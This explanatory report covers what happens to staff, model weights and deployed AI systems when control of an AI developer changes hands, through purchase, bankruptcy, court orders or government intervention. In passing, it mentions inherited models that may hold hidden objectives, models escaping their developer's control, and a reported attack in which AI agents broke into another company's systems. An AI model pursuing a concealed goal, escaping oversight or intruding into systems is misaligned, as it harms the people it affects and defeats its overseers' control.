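# Changes of control at AI developers, and whether to keep the staff and systems

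## What changes hands when an AI developer changes control

An AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models and, in most cases, runs them for customers. A control transition occurs when effective authority over a developer, or over one of its AI systems, passes from one party to another. It can result from a purchase, a boardroom dismissal, a bankruptcy, a court ruling or a government order. The new controller inherits researchers, engineers and working AI models that somebody else chose, and must decide which to keep.

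SpaceX faced that decision in August 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI start-up xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cursor makes an assistant that helps programmers write and debug code. About a week earlier, its staff had learned at a company meeting that the Cursor name would probably disappear over the following months, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026), which cited The Information. On the day of the closing, Cursor (2026) announced that the team would have access to SpaceX's graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, "while keeping the work familiar".

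The team and the product stayed, but two weeks later OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* had reported in June that Cursor relied mainly on models from those two companies. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). OpenAI and SpaceX settled in December with a new agreement and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). By then the product was called Grok Build, and SpaceX had owned it for three months without knowing whether it could keep offering some of the models its customers used.

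### Four things that can move separately

Legal authority, assets, people and the AI systems already in use can each pass to a new controller without the others.

Legal authority is the right to make decisions that bind the organisation, such as appointing directors, signing contracts, hiring and dismissing staff, or ordering a model switched off. It usually comes with a majority of the voting shares. A government can take over some of these decisions without taking the shares, which is why The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalization as a question of custody, release authority and access controls more than of ownership. In 2026, for example, the US government required restrictions on access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without changing who owned the company.

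The assets are the model weights, the code, the data and the contracts for computing power. The weights are the very large collection of numbers that makes up most of a current AI model. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model's outputs become useful. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), quoting earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, explains that weights are closely guarded because they condense the computing, data and algorithmic work that went into training, and because in some cases a person who obtains them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

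A new owner who receives the weights may not be the only one who has them, because a departing insider could have kept a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it found that some developers commit to protecting weights against insiders while others have made no public security commitments.

Model weights are of little use without the computing power to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which the computing needed for training levels off while the computing needed to run each model grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model on the scale of today's leading services would spend far more on running it than its developer had spent on training it. The scenario concerns theft, but a lawful owner whose computing contracts lapsed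 on a change of control would face the same expense.

Running a trained model is called inference. A user's request goes to a machine that has the weights loaded in its chips' memory, and the machine computes a reply and sends it back. A popular service repeats this millions of times with the same fixed set of weights. Training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in chip memory, describes inference as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. The people who run inference day to day are the operators. They replace failed machines, find capacity when demand jumps, install security fixes, watch for misuse, and take the service down when something goes badly wrong.

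The three groups of staff who matter in a transition are operators, researchers who design and train models, and safety staff who test the models and build their safeguards. The groups overlap, and their work is hard to separate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes building a large model as the work of many teams, so many people can access the weights. A dedicated team therefore continuously monitors who has access to which part of the infrastructure and how each person uses it. A new owner who lost that team in the first week would not have a clear idea of who else could access the model.

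Much of what such people know is tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. An engineer may know which odd-looking setting in the training code is deliberate, which alarm usually means nothing, or why the team abandoned an approach that looks attractive on paper. A successor with every file can still lack all of this. *The company is not the capability*, by the lawyers Obhan and Chimni (2026), therefore warns buyers that acquiring the company, its code or its intellectual property may not secure the ability to keep developing the AI. Its opening case is Windsurf, another coding start-up. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025), Windsurf's founders and several researchers left for Google in July 2025, and Google also licensed its technology. Most of Windsurf's 250 staff stayed behind,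 and a rival, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained. Google's part was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company.

The AI systems in use also change hands. A deployed system includes the weights, the instructions that steer the model, the filters around it, the software tools it may operate, and the customers who have built their own work on it. An inherited system is one that earlier management built and that still runs after a control transition. Unlike a patent or a lease, it keeps producing text, code and actions while its new owners are still learning what they have bought. It may also contain a hidden objective, meaning a goal or loyalty that someone trained into the model and that the present owner does not know about. Having the weights is not enough to reveal such an objective.

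### Takeover, shutdown and intervention

In a takeover, a new party gains authority over the developer, which keeps operating. The simplest form is a purchase. A board can also shift control without anyone selling a share by dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in 2023. Ownership can also change while the same person stays in control. When SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026, the legal owner changed but Musk remained in charge, because he was combining two of his own ventures (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*).

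In a shutdown, the developer stops operating and nobody takes it over as a whole. The owners or a liquidator may sell, store or delete the weights. The staff find other jobs, and the systems stop running unless customers have copies they can run themselves. Bankruptcy can end in a shutdown, or in a takeover if a buyer keeps the business going.

In a legal or government intervention, a court or public authority imposes decisions on the developer. The order may cover a single model or the whole company, and it may last a few days or indefinitely. An article in the Cairo Review describes how such control might build up in the United States. Reporting duties and model evaluations would come first, followed by a government say over risky deployments, then classified development work and priority access to hardware. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those measures failed or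 a crisis struck. According to the article, soft nationalization, in which state control grows while the company stays privately owned, is already under way, but formal nationalization is some distance off. This is one analyst's forecast, though the early steps he describes have happened.

A sale, a chief executive's dismissal and an emergency order differ in how much warning people get. SpaceX and Cursor became partners in April 2026, four months before the sale closed. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported in June that Cursor employees had already spent weeks in xAI's offices working on a joint model. A dismissal or an emergency order gives people no such chance to work together beforehand. A sudden event that unsettles who is in charge is called a governance shock, and it can force people to make decisions about staff and systems they have never worked with.

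### The choices open to a new controller

Broadly, a new controller can choose among four courses, and can choose differently for the people and for the systems.

| Choice | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Staff stay in their posts on ordinary terms | The model stays in service with its existing permissions |
| Keep for a limited time, under supervision | Staff stay for a set period while successors learn the work | The model stays in service with fewer permissions, closer monitoring and a date for review |
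| Replace | New recruits, or the new owner's own staff, take over the work | Another model takes over the work |
| Close down | The posts disappear | Operators withdraw the model, then store or delete its weights |

Keeping staff for a limited time often depends on a retention agreement, a contract that pays them to stay for a set period after a change of control.

Musk's companies followed two of these courses within one year. SpaceX kept the team at Cursor, while Musk announced that xAI would be rebuilt "from the foundations up", according to Dagens' *Elon Musk admits*, which cites a report in Fortune. By then, nine of xAI's eleven co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024. Recruiters were going back through applicants the company had once rejected, and a project to build an AI with the abilities of an office worker had stopped shortly after its leader left. According to The Decoder,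 Musk had been moving people from Tesla and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite business, to fill the gaps, and the Cursor purchase was likely to give xAI the engineers it lacked.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this replacement was by choice. Musk wrote that the company's growth had "required parting ways with some people", while the two co-founders who resigned in the days after the merger appeared to leave on good terms, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). In any change of control, staff who are asked to stay may decline. Keeping a system can also depend on outsiders, as SpaceX found when OpenAI gave notice.

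The choices for people and systems also affect each other. A controller who keeps a model and replaces its staff has a running system whose makers are no longer there to explain it. One who keeps the staff and withdraws the model loses the service for a while but retains the people best placed to examine the model. Losing the staff is also harder to undo than withdrawing the model, because operators can reload stored weights later, while a research team that has scattered to rival companies is hard to reassemble.

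### Continuity and safety

A new controller may want a transition to preserve both continuity, meaning that service and research go on, and safety, meaning that the safeguards, the monitoring and the ability to stop a system survive. The same steps often serve both goals, since the operators who keep a model running are also the people who know how to shut it off.

Not all safeguards transfer to a new owner in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many, such as limits on content and use, are built into the weights or closely connected parts of the model. The new owner receives these with the files and can remove them. Monitoring depends on staff and a running organisation, so it can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

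The aftermath of xAI's merger with SpaceX shows how the two aims can conflict. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, and Jimmy Ba followed a day later. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba had led both research and safety. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) counts at least eleven engineers who also said that week that they were leaving. Judged by continuity, the company came through, since two other co-founders stayed to help run the reorganisation and new versions of Grok, the company's chatbot, came out in July and August.

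There is less evidence on safety, and it is more worrying. Ha reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". At least one of the two former employees in The Verge's report had left before the February departures, so the merger cannot account for everything they described. Observer adds that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, remained an adviser. Still, the company lost its head of safety while its chatbot was in public use. A controller in that position can keep the chatbot running with weaker oversight until a successor has learned the job, or restrict it until then and lose users and revenue. The controller could avoid this choice by retaining the safety staff, but only if they agree to stay.

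### Where the evidence comes from

Few AI developers have changed control, so much of the evidence on whether to keep or replace staff and systems comes from elsewhere. Law and economic theory can establish who is entitled to decide and why staff may have leverage over an owner, but not how much. The cases at AI companies are the closest match, though they are recent and many of the accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Statistical studies of staff loss cover far more departures, but they mostly examine other kinds of work and measure output rather than safety. Failed banks, an occupied nuclear plant and closed research programmes show what happens to operators and their knowledge under a new authority or after a closure, although banks and reactors rely more on established procedures and public supervision than AI developers do. Tests for hidden objectives in AI models are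 directly relevant to inherited systems, but the researchers have usually planted the objective themselves, and one that somebody really meant to conceal could be harder to find.

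## Legal routes to control, and their limits

A new controller's powers depend on how it gained control. A company that buys every share in a developer can choose the directors and, through them, decide almost everything. A judge or government agency can decide only what the law allows, and usually leaves the existing managers in place. The table compares the main routes. All but the last row describe US law.

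| Route | Legal authority | Assets | People | AI systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the board | Passes to the board's new appointee | Stay with the company | Stay employed, free to resign | Keep running |
| Share purchase | Passes to the buyer | Stay with the company, though some contracts may end | Stay employed, free to resign | Pass with the company |
| Asset purchase | Covers only what the buyer acquires | Chosen assets pass; contracts often need consent | Buyer must hire them | Pass if weights and computing do |
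| Bankruptcy sale | Managers or a trustee, under a court, until the sale | Pass free of most old claims; some licences cannot pass | Buyer must hire them | May stop before a buyer appears |
| Court injunction | Stays with managers, within the order | Stay with the company | Stay employed | May have to change or stop |
| Defense Production Act order | Stays with managers, who must put the government first | Government gets priority, not ownership | Act excludes employment contracts | May have to serve the government first |
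| Government equity stake | Depends on votes and vetoes | Stay with the company | Stay employed | Keep running |
| European Commission order | Stays with managers | Stay with the company | Stay employed | May have to leave the EU market |

### Dismissal by the board

Appointment by the board is the quickest route to lasting authority over an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and in Delaware the directors appoint and remove executives. A majority of the board can dismiss a chief executive at a single meeting, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in 2023. The chief executive may be entitled to severance pay but has no right to stay in office.

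Very little else changes. The company still owns the weights, has its computing contracts and employs its staff, so a successor can start giving instructions the same evening. Investors who object can try to replace the directors. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. The usual exception is a company with a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year and shareholders normally need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove one early.

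### Purchase of shares or assets

A buyer with a majority of the voting shares can elect the directors. The company remains the same legal person and generally keeps its contracts and employees. But some contracts let the other side withdraw after a change of control, and SpaceX nearly lost OpenAI's models for the former Cursor product because of such a clause.

Directors who favour a sale normally sign a merger agreement and put it to a shareholder vote. If they oppose one, the bidder can make a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders. Either course takes time when the company is large, because the parties have to notify the US antitrust authorities and usually wait at least thirty days. A full investigation can last many months, and staff can look for other work during the wait.

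A buyer can also buy particular assets, such as the weights, the code and the data, and leave the company's debts behind. It then needs the consent of many of the seller's suppliers to take over their contracts, and a cloud provider that dislikes the new customer may refuse or ask for better terms. In the United States, employees do not transfer with the assets, so the buyer has to offer them jobs, which they can decline. In the European Union, employment contracts generally transfer with a business that changes hands as a going concern, but an employee can refuse to go.

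### Bankruptcy

A company usually files for bankruptcy itself, although creditors can sometimes force it to. In a reorganisation under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the existing managers normally stay in charge under court supervision, while in a liquidation under chapter 7 a trustee replaces them. An authority can put a failing bank into resolution to keep its essential services running, but no US agency has a comparable procedure for a failing AI developer.

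When a developer files for bankruptcy, almost everything it owns becomes part of the estate, the pool of assets available to pay creditors. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by three lawyers at the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains why it may be hard to say what that pool contains. A developer's own code and data may be bound up with components that belong to others, including licensed datasets, rented infrastructure and another company's model weights. The estate holds only the developer's rights in these components, and some of those rights may not survive a sale.

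Licences are the main difficulty. The Bankruptcy Code generally lets a bankrupt company keep the contracts worth having, drop the rest, and transfer a contract to a buyer even if its terms forbid this. An exception applies where other law lets the other party refuse to deal with anyone but the original customer. Courts have held that this exception can cover non-exclusive licences of intellectual property, which developers that build on another company's model often have.

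Federal courts disagree about whether a company in bankruptcy may keep such a licence if it cannot transfer it. Suppose a developer's main product is built on another company's weights, which it adapted under a non-exclusive licence, and the developer wants to reorganise without selling anything. According to Morgan Lewis, courts in the Third and Ninth Circuits, which include Delaware and California, do not let the developer keep the licence without the licensor's consent if the law would forbid a transfer, even if none is planned. In the First and Fifth Circuits, which include Massachusetts and Texas, the developer loses the licence only if it intends to transfer it. A bankruptcy court in New York has ruled that existing managers may keep the licence but a trustee may not. Where the developer files could therefore determine whether it keeps its main product.

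Computing contracts raise the simpler problem of money. To keep one, the estate generally has to make up missed payments and show that it can make future ones. A developer that failed because it could not pay for its chips would face the same bill at the start of its reorganisation. *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), by two lawyers at Spencer Fane, ranks a failed AI company's storage and computing contracts second in value, after its data and records.

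Those records include years of internal messages, engineering tickets and notes on why a team made its choices, so a buyer who obtains them gets a partial written record of the staff's tacit knowledge. Spencer Fane's lawyers, who see the records mainly as training data, warn that an unreviewed archive is likely to contain confidential legal advice, other companies' trade secrets and personal information. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, who reports on the risks but cannot veto the sale.

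The assets are usually sold under section 363 of the Code. With the court's approval, the buyer takes them free of the seller's debts and most other claims, often within weeks or a few months. Spencer Fane's lawyers doubt that this protection would be enough for a trained model. If the developer copied protected works without permission, the sale order may shield the buyer from claims over that copying, but putting the model into service is a new act for which the buyer could be liable. It is also unsettled whether a model can lawfully be used after the licences for its training data end.

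If a bankrupt developer abandons a licence it has granted, the customer can usually keep using the intellectual property as it stood. That helps a business with its own copy of the weights, but one that sends its requests to the developer's machines has no equivalent right to continued service.

Bankruptcy law also makes it harder to pay people to stay. A court can approve retention bonuses for ordinary engineers if the circumstances justify them. Directors, officers and others in control can receive them only if they have a genuine offer elsewhere at the same pay or better and their work is essential to the survival of the business. The Bankruptcy Code also caps the amount. Congress wrote these limits to stop executives enriching themselves at creditors' expense. At an AI developer, they could also apply to a head of research or safety whom the creditors want to keep.

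Predictions of how judges will treat all this are largely guesswork. Both firms sell advice on such cases, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulties, but Morgan Lewis is right that there have been almost no bankruptcies to learn from. The best-known filing, by Builder.ai's company in Delaware in June 2025, mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI.

### Court orders

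Anyone with a legal claim against a developer can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours without hearing the other side, and that order can last up to fourteen days. A longer order requires a hearing. The managers stay in charge throughout, but they risk punishment for contempt if they disobey.

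Judges have reasons to hesitate to interfere with a trained model. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics during their copyright suit. According to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*, she found the request too vague because the publishers' list of 500 songs was only illustrative. She added that an order to retrain released models or rebuild the training data "could impose unforeseeable costs on Anthropic". The ruling does not rule out a narrower request, and a judge might weigh those costs differently if lives were at stake.

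Eight states have since asked for far more. Their suit against OpenAI asks a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, and to bar the creation of models capable of improving themselves until OpenAI can ensure that such models share human values. If a judge granted this, OpenAI would keep its owners, managers and weights but lose much of its freedom to use those weights. Lawsuits can also challenge who governs a developer, as Musk's did against OpenAI, and attorneys general can negotiate conditions, as they did when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

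### The Defense Production Act and government stakes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of its other business. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. With an AI developer, the government would most naturally use the Act to demand computing capacity or priority access to an existing model, and such an order could take effect in days. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

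It is much less clear that the Act would let a president compel a developer to train a new model, remove a safeguard or hand over its weights. The original statute included a power to requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953, and most of what remains expires unless Congress renews it. The power to make a company fill government orders first expressly excludes contracts of employment, so a president cannot use it to make an engineer stay.

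Outright seizure would need some other legal basis. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. The government had no one else to operate the mills, and while the seizure lasted it asked the presidents of the steel companies to keep running them on its behalf.

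Governments can also gain influence by agreement, as shareholders. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gave it little formal control. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. That share required no large investment, but it gives the government a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or transferring production abroad.

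A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model, the export of its weights or the sale of the company. This would be a direct form of soft nationalization. Negotiating a stake normally takes weeks or months, and the government has to offer something in return, such as money, contracts or regulatory approval. Staff would keep the same employer, though some might not want to work under such an arrangement.

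Export controls gave Washington a faster instrument in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

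The Commission cannot appoint managers or take possession of weights, and its orders concern the European market. An American developer could comply by withdrawing a model from Europe and running it everywhere else. The procedures also give the developer opportunities to respond, so they suit a dispute over inadequate safeguards better than an overnight emergency. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

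### Defences against a takeover

Founders who fear losing control to shareholders usually give themselves shares with extra votes. SpaceX's flotation concentrated power in Musk. Anthropic, according to the prospectus for its Nasdaq flotation, divides control between two bodies and leaves ordinary investors in the minority.

The first body is Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. It holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however small the founders' financial stake becomes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that a majority of the members decides how to cast that vote, so four members can decide it. The founders also own ordinary shares, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering. Together with the Class F share, these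 holdings would give the seven about 61 per cent if they all voted the same way.

The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023 to represent interests beyond those of shareholders. Its single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' votes count in electing the other directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on the filing. Strategic partners have only minimal voting rights, though a developer might find it hard to refuse their money and computing power.

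A hostile bidder would therefore have to win over both bodies. It could buy every share on the market and still lack a majority, and a merger would need the support of a board that the trust can change. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or the removal of directors.

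A hostile takeover of the company is almost impossible, but the founders are less secure against the trust. A board majority chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to replace those directors. Whether this is a safeguard or a weakness depends on one's view of the trustees.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and the Class F stock no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms. A new majority shareholder would then normally need two annual elections to gain control of the board. If the Class T stock passes to someone who does not share the company's mission, directors must still follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. This protection may be weak, because in Delaware only shareholders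 can sue to enforce that duty. None of these defences would help against a bankruptcy, a government order or a mass resignation.

### A draft law on halting models

The United States has no general statute that lets an official or judge halt a dangerous AI model. Anthropic has proposed one. It confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, hours after Politico reported on the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

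The process would start with independent evaluators, whom developers could pay directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, and no other federal agency could act on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

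The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this would exclude AI-powered fraud and any danger to fewer people. An order would apply only to the model and would not change the developer's ownership, management or staff.

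*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the first reactions from people who had read the draft bill. Nathan Calvin thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. The department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, the court would not have to defer to the department's findings, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft also appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. The eight states are seeking such an order in their case against OpenAI.

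Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker in key ways than the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill from July. He also saw a case for a weak emergency power for those who do not trust the executive to use a strong one responsibly. Anthropic had recent experience to draw on. The legal scholar Rozenshtein notes that days before the government's export-control letter in June, Amodei had argued for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

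Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can on urgent workplace dangers, but with a safeguard against abuse. He pointed out that a judge could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and he promised to clarify the states' role. He also said the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on action by every other agency, unless the ban has exceptions.

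The blogger thezvi quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. He thinks officials should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone. His best example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. The draft's test covers future harm, so a judge could in principle act before anyone was hurt, but the department would have to prove that a disaster on that scale was imminent while the evidence was still incomplete. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

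### Employees can leave

A court can order a company to hand over its model weights, but American courts will not order an employee to keep working. The remedy for breaking an employment contract is normally money, and most US technology workers can resign at any time without breaking one.

In many places, an employer can use a non-compete clause to stop a departing employee from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all such clauses, including those signed in other states. The main exception covers people who sell their share of a business. A buyer can therefore stop a founder who sells their stake from competing, but not the salaried engineers who build the models.

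Trade secret law gives a controller only partial protection when staff leave. A researcher who copies weights or code on the way out commits a civil wrong, and perhaps a crime, but is free to leave with an understanding of how to train models. California courts have refused to block a new job merely because the employee would inevitably draw on what they know. A controller who wants people to stay has to persuade them, usually with a retention agreement or shares that they forfeit if they leave early.

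### The government's own experts

A government that took over a developer might struggle to replace unwilling staff with its own. The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. The government's teams at the national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, are small and overstretched. Most of the expertise is in companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

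Even the faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months. One programme for borrowing staff excludes employees of profit-making companies, which rules out staff at the leading AI developers. Outside consultants may not do work that an agency's regular employees already do. A third authority could fill a critical need in days or a couple of weeks, but for no more than 60 days in a year. That might be long enough to trace a fault, but it is hardly long enough to learn how a developer's systems work and then run them.

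Security clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Foreign citizens, who make up a significant share of the AI experts working in the United States, cannot get a clearance, and past drug use may disqualify or discourage others.

Conflict-of-interest law makes it harder for the people who know a developer best to join the government, because much of their pay comes as shares. Federal criminal law forbids government employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that directly affects their finances. An engineer who held shares in a developer would normally have to sell them or obtain a waiver before joining the government and helping to decide what happened to the company. Congress has relaxed some other rules for temporary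 appointees, who serve up to 130 days a year and may keep drawing a salary from their usual employer, but the criminal prohibition still applies to them.

The government could avoid some of these rules by using contractors, but choosing one through the normal process can take up to two years unless an agency has made arrangements in advance. Contractors may not direct federal employees or exercise the government's discretion. The agency also needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work, and it cannot make up for a lack of them by contract. The Institute's main proposal is a reserve corps of specialists whom the government would vet, clear and train before a crisis.

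It addressed short emergencies, such as the theft of a model, and running a whole developer would take more people for longer. If the government left the company in private hands, it would avoid much of this problem, because the engineers would stay on the company's payroll and need no federal appointment. But if the work became classified, they would need clearances, and foreign citizens would have to move to other work or leave.

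## Why staff can outweigh legal ownership

A new controller may hold every share, or a valid government order, and still depend on engineers it cannot compel to stay. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since at least the 1970s, often between buyers and suppliers. Their theory explains how people who own none of a company's assets can claim much of its value, and when an owner can do without them.

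### What an owner owns

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every eventuality. Whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves open, and economists call this power residual control rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells better than expected. If the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. An AI developer's contract with a customer might similarly fix the price and speed of the service but leave the owner of the weights to decide whether to retrain, restrict or delete the model.

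Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. This power gives the owner indirect control over staff, because a researcher who needs a company's chips and models to do her work has a reason to please whoever can lock her out. The owner can also dismiss people selectively. A customer who dislikes the developer's head of research can only stop buying from the company, but an owner can remove that person and keep the other staff and the weights.

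An owner's power over staff is limited because, as Hart and Moore put it, a boss has no direct control over workers' skills "in the absence of slavery".

They illustrate the consequences with a luxury yacht. Its chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than the training cost, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper. The chef then expects half of the 240, or 120, so he learns the cuisine.

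The skipper gets nothing in the second case because he is easy to replace, and the same would be true of an engineer whose job many others could do. The chef's calculation matters after a takeover because staff have to keep learning. If a government veto means researchers need one more party's agreement before they benefit from their work, they have less reason to spend a year mastering systems that only this company uses.

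*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994) extends the point about skills. Human capital is inalienable in that people can always stop using their skills, whatever they have signed. In the working-paper version, Hart and Moore (1991) describe an investor who funds an entrepreneur's project. Suppose the project earns 10 in each of two periods and its assets are worth nothing without him. He agrees to give the investor 8 each time and keep 2, but after the first period he threatens to quit. She could only seize the worthless assets, so she accepts 5 for the second period instead of the 8 she was owed.

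Hart and Moore assumed that the entrepreneur could earn nothing without the assets. Senior AI researchers are in a stronger position because rival developers want to hire them. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025 he was leaving Anthropic for a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, which had also hired from Google DeepMind and Character AI, according to Fortune (2025). Safety staff can move between developers too. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, has since joined Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

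### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a new controller owns all of a developer's assets, including the weights, code and computing contracts. The assets and current staff are worth 100 together. If all the staff left, the assets would be worth 30 to the owner, after the cost of finding and paying replacements. The staff could earn 40 elsewhere.

If the two sides separate, the owner has 30 and the staff have 40, for a total of 70. Together they have 100, so staying together creates a surplus of 30. If they split the surplus equally, as Grossman and Hart do in their model, the owner gets 30 + 15 = 45 and the staff get 40 + 15 = 55. The owner ends up with less than half of the value despite having legal title to every asset.

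Neither side will accept less than it could get by walking away. Owning the assets raises what the owner would have left if negotiations failed, but it does not entitle the owner to a larger share of the extra value a deal would create. Anything that changes what either side would get without a deal will change the outcome.

| Invented case | Together | Assets alone | Staff elsewhere | Surplus | Owner gets | Staff get |
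|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Rivals cut back hiring | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Successors know more of the work | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| AI does most of the work | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |

In the last row, automation lets the owner run the company with few people, and rivals that have automated their own work no longer pay much for the staff. If rivals had not automated, the assets alone would be worth 80 and the staff could still earn 40 elsewhere. The two sides would have 120 apart and only 100 together, so they would separate.

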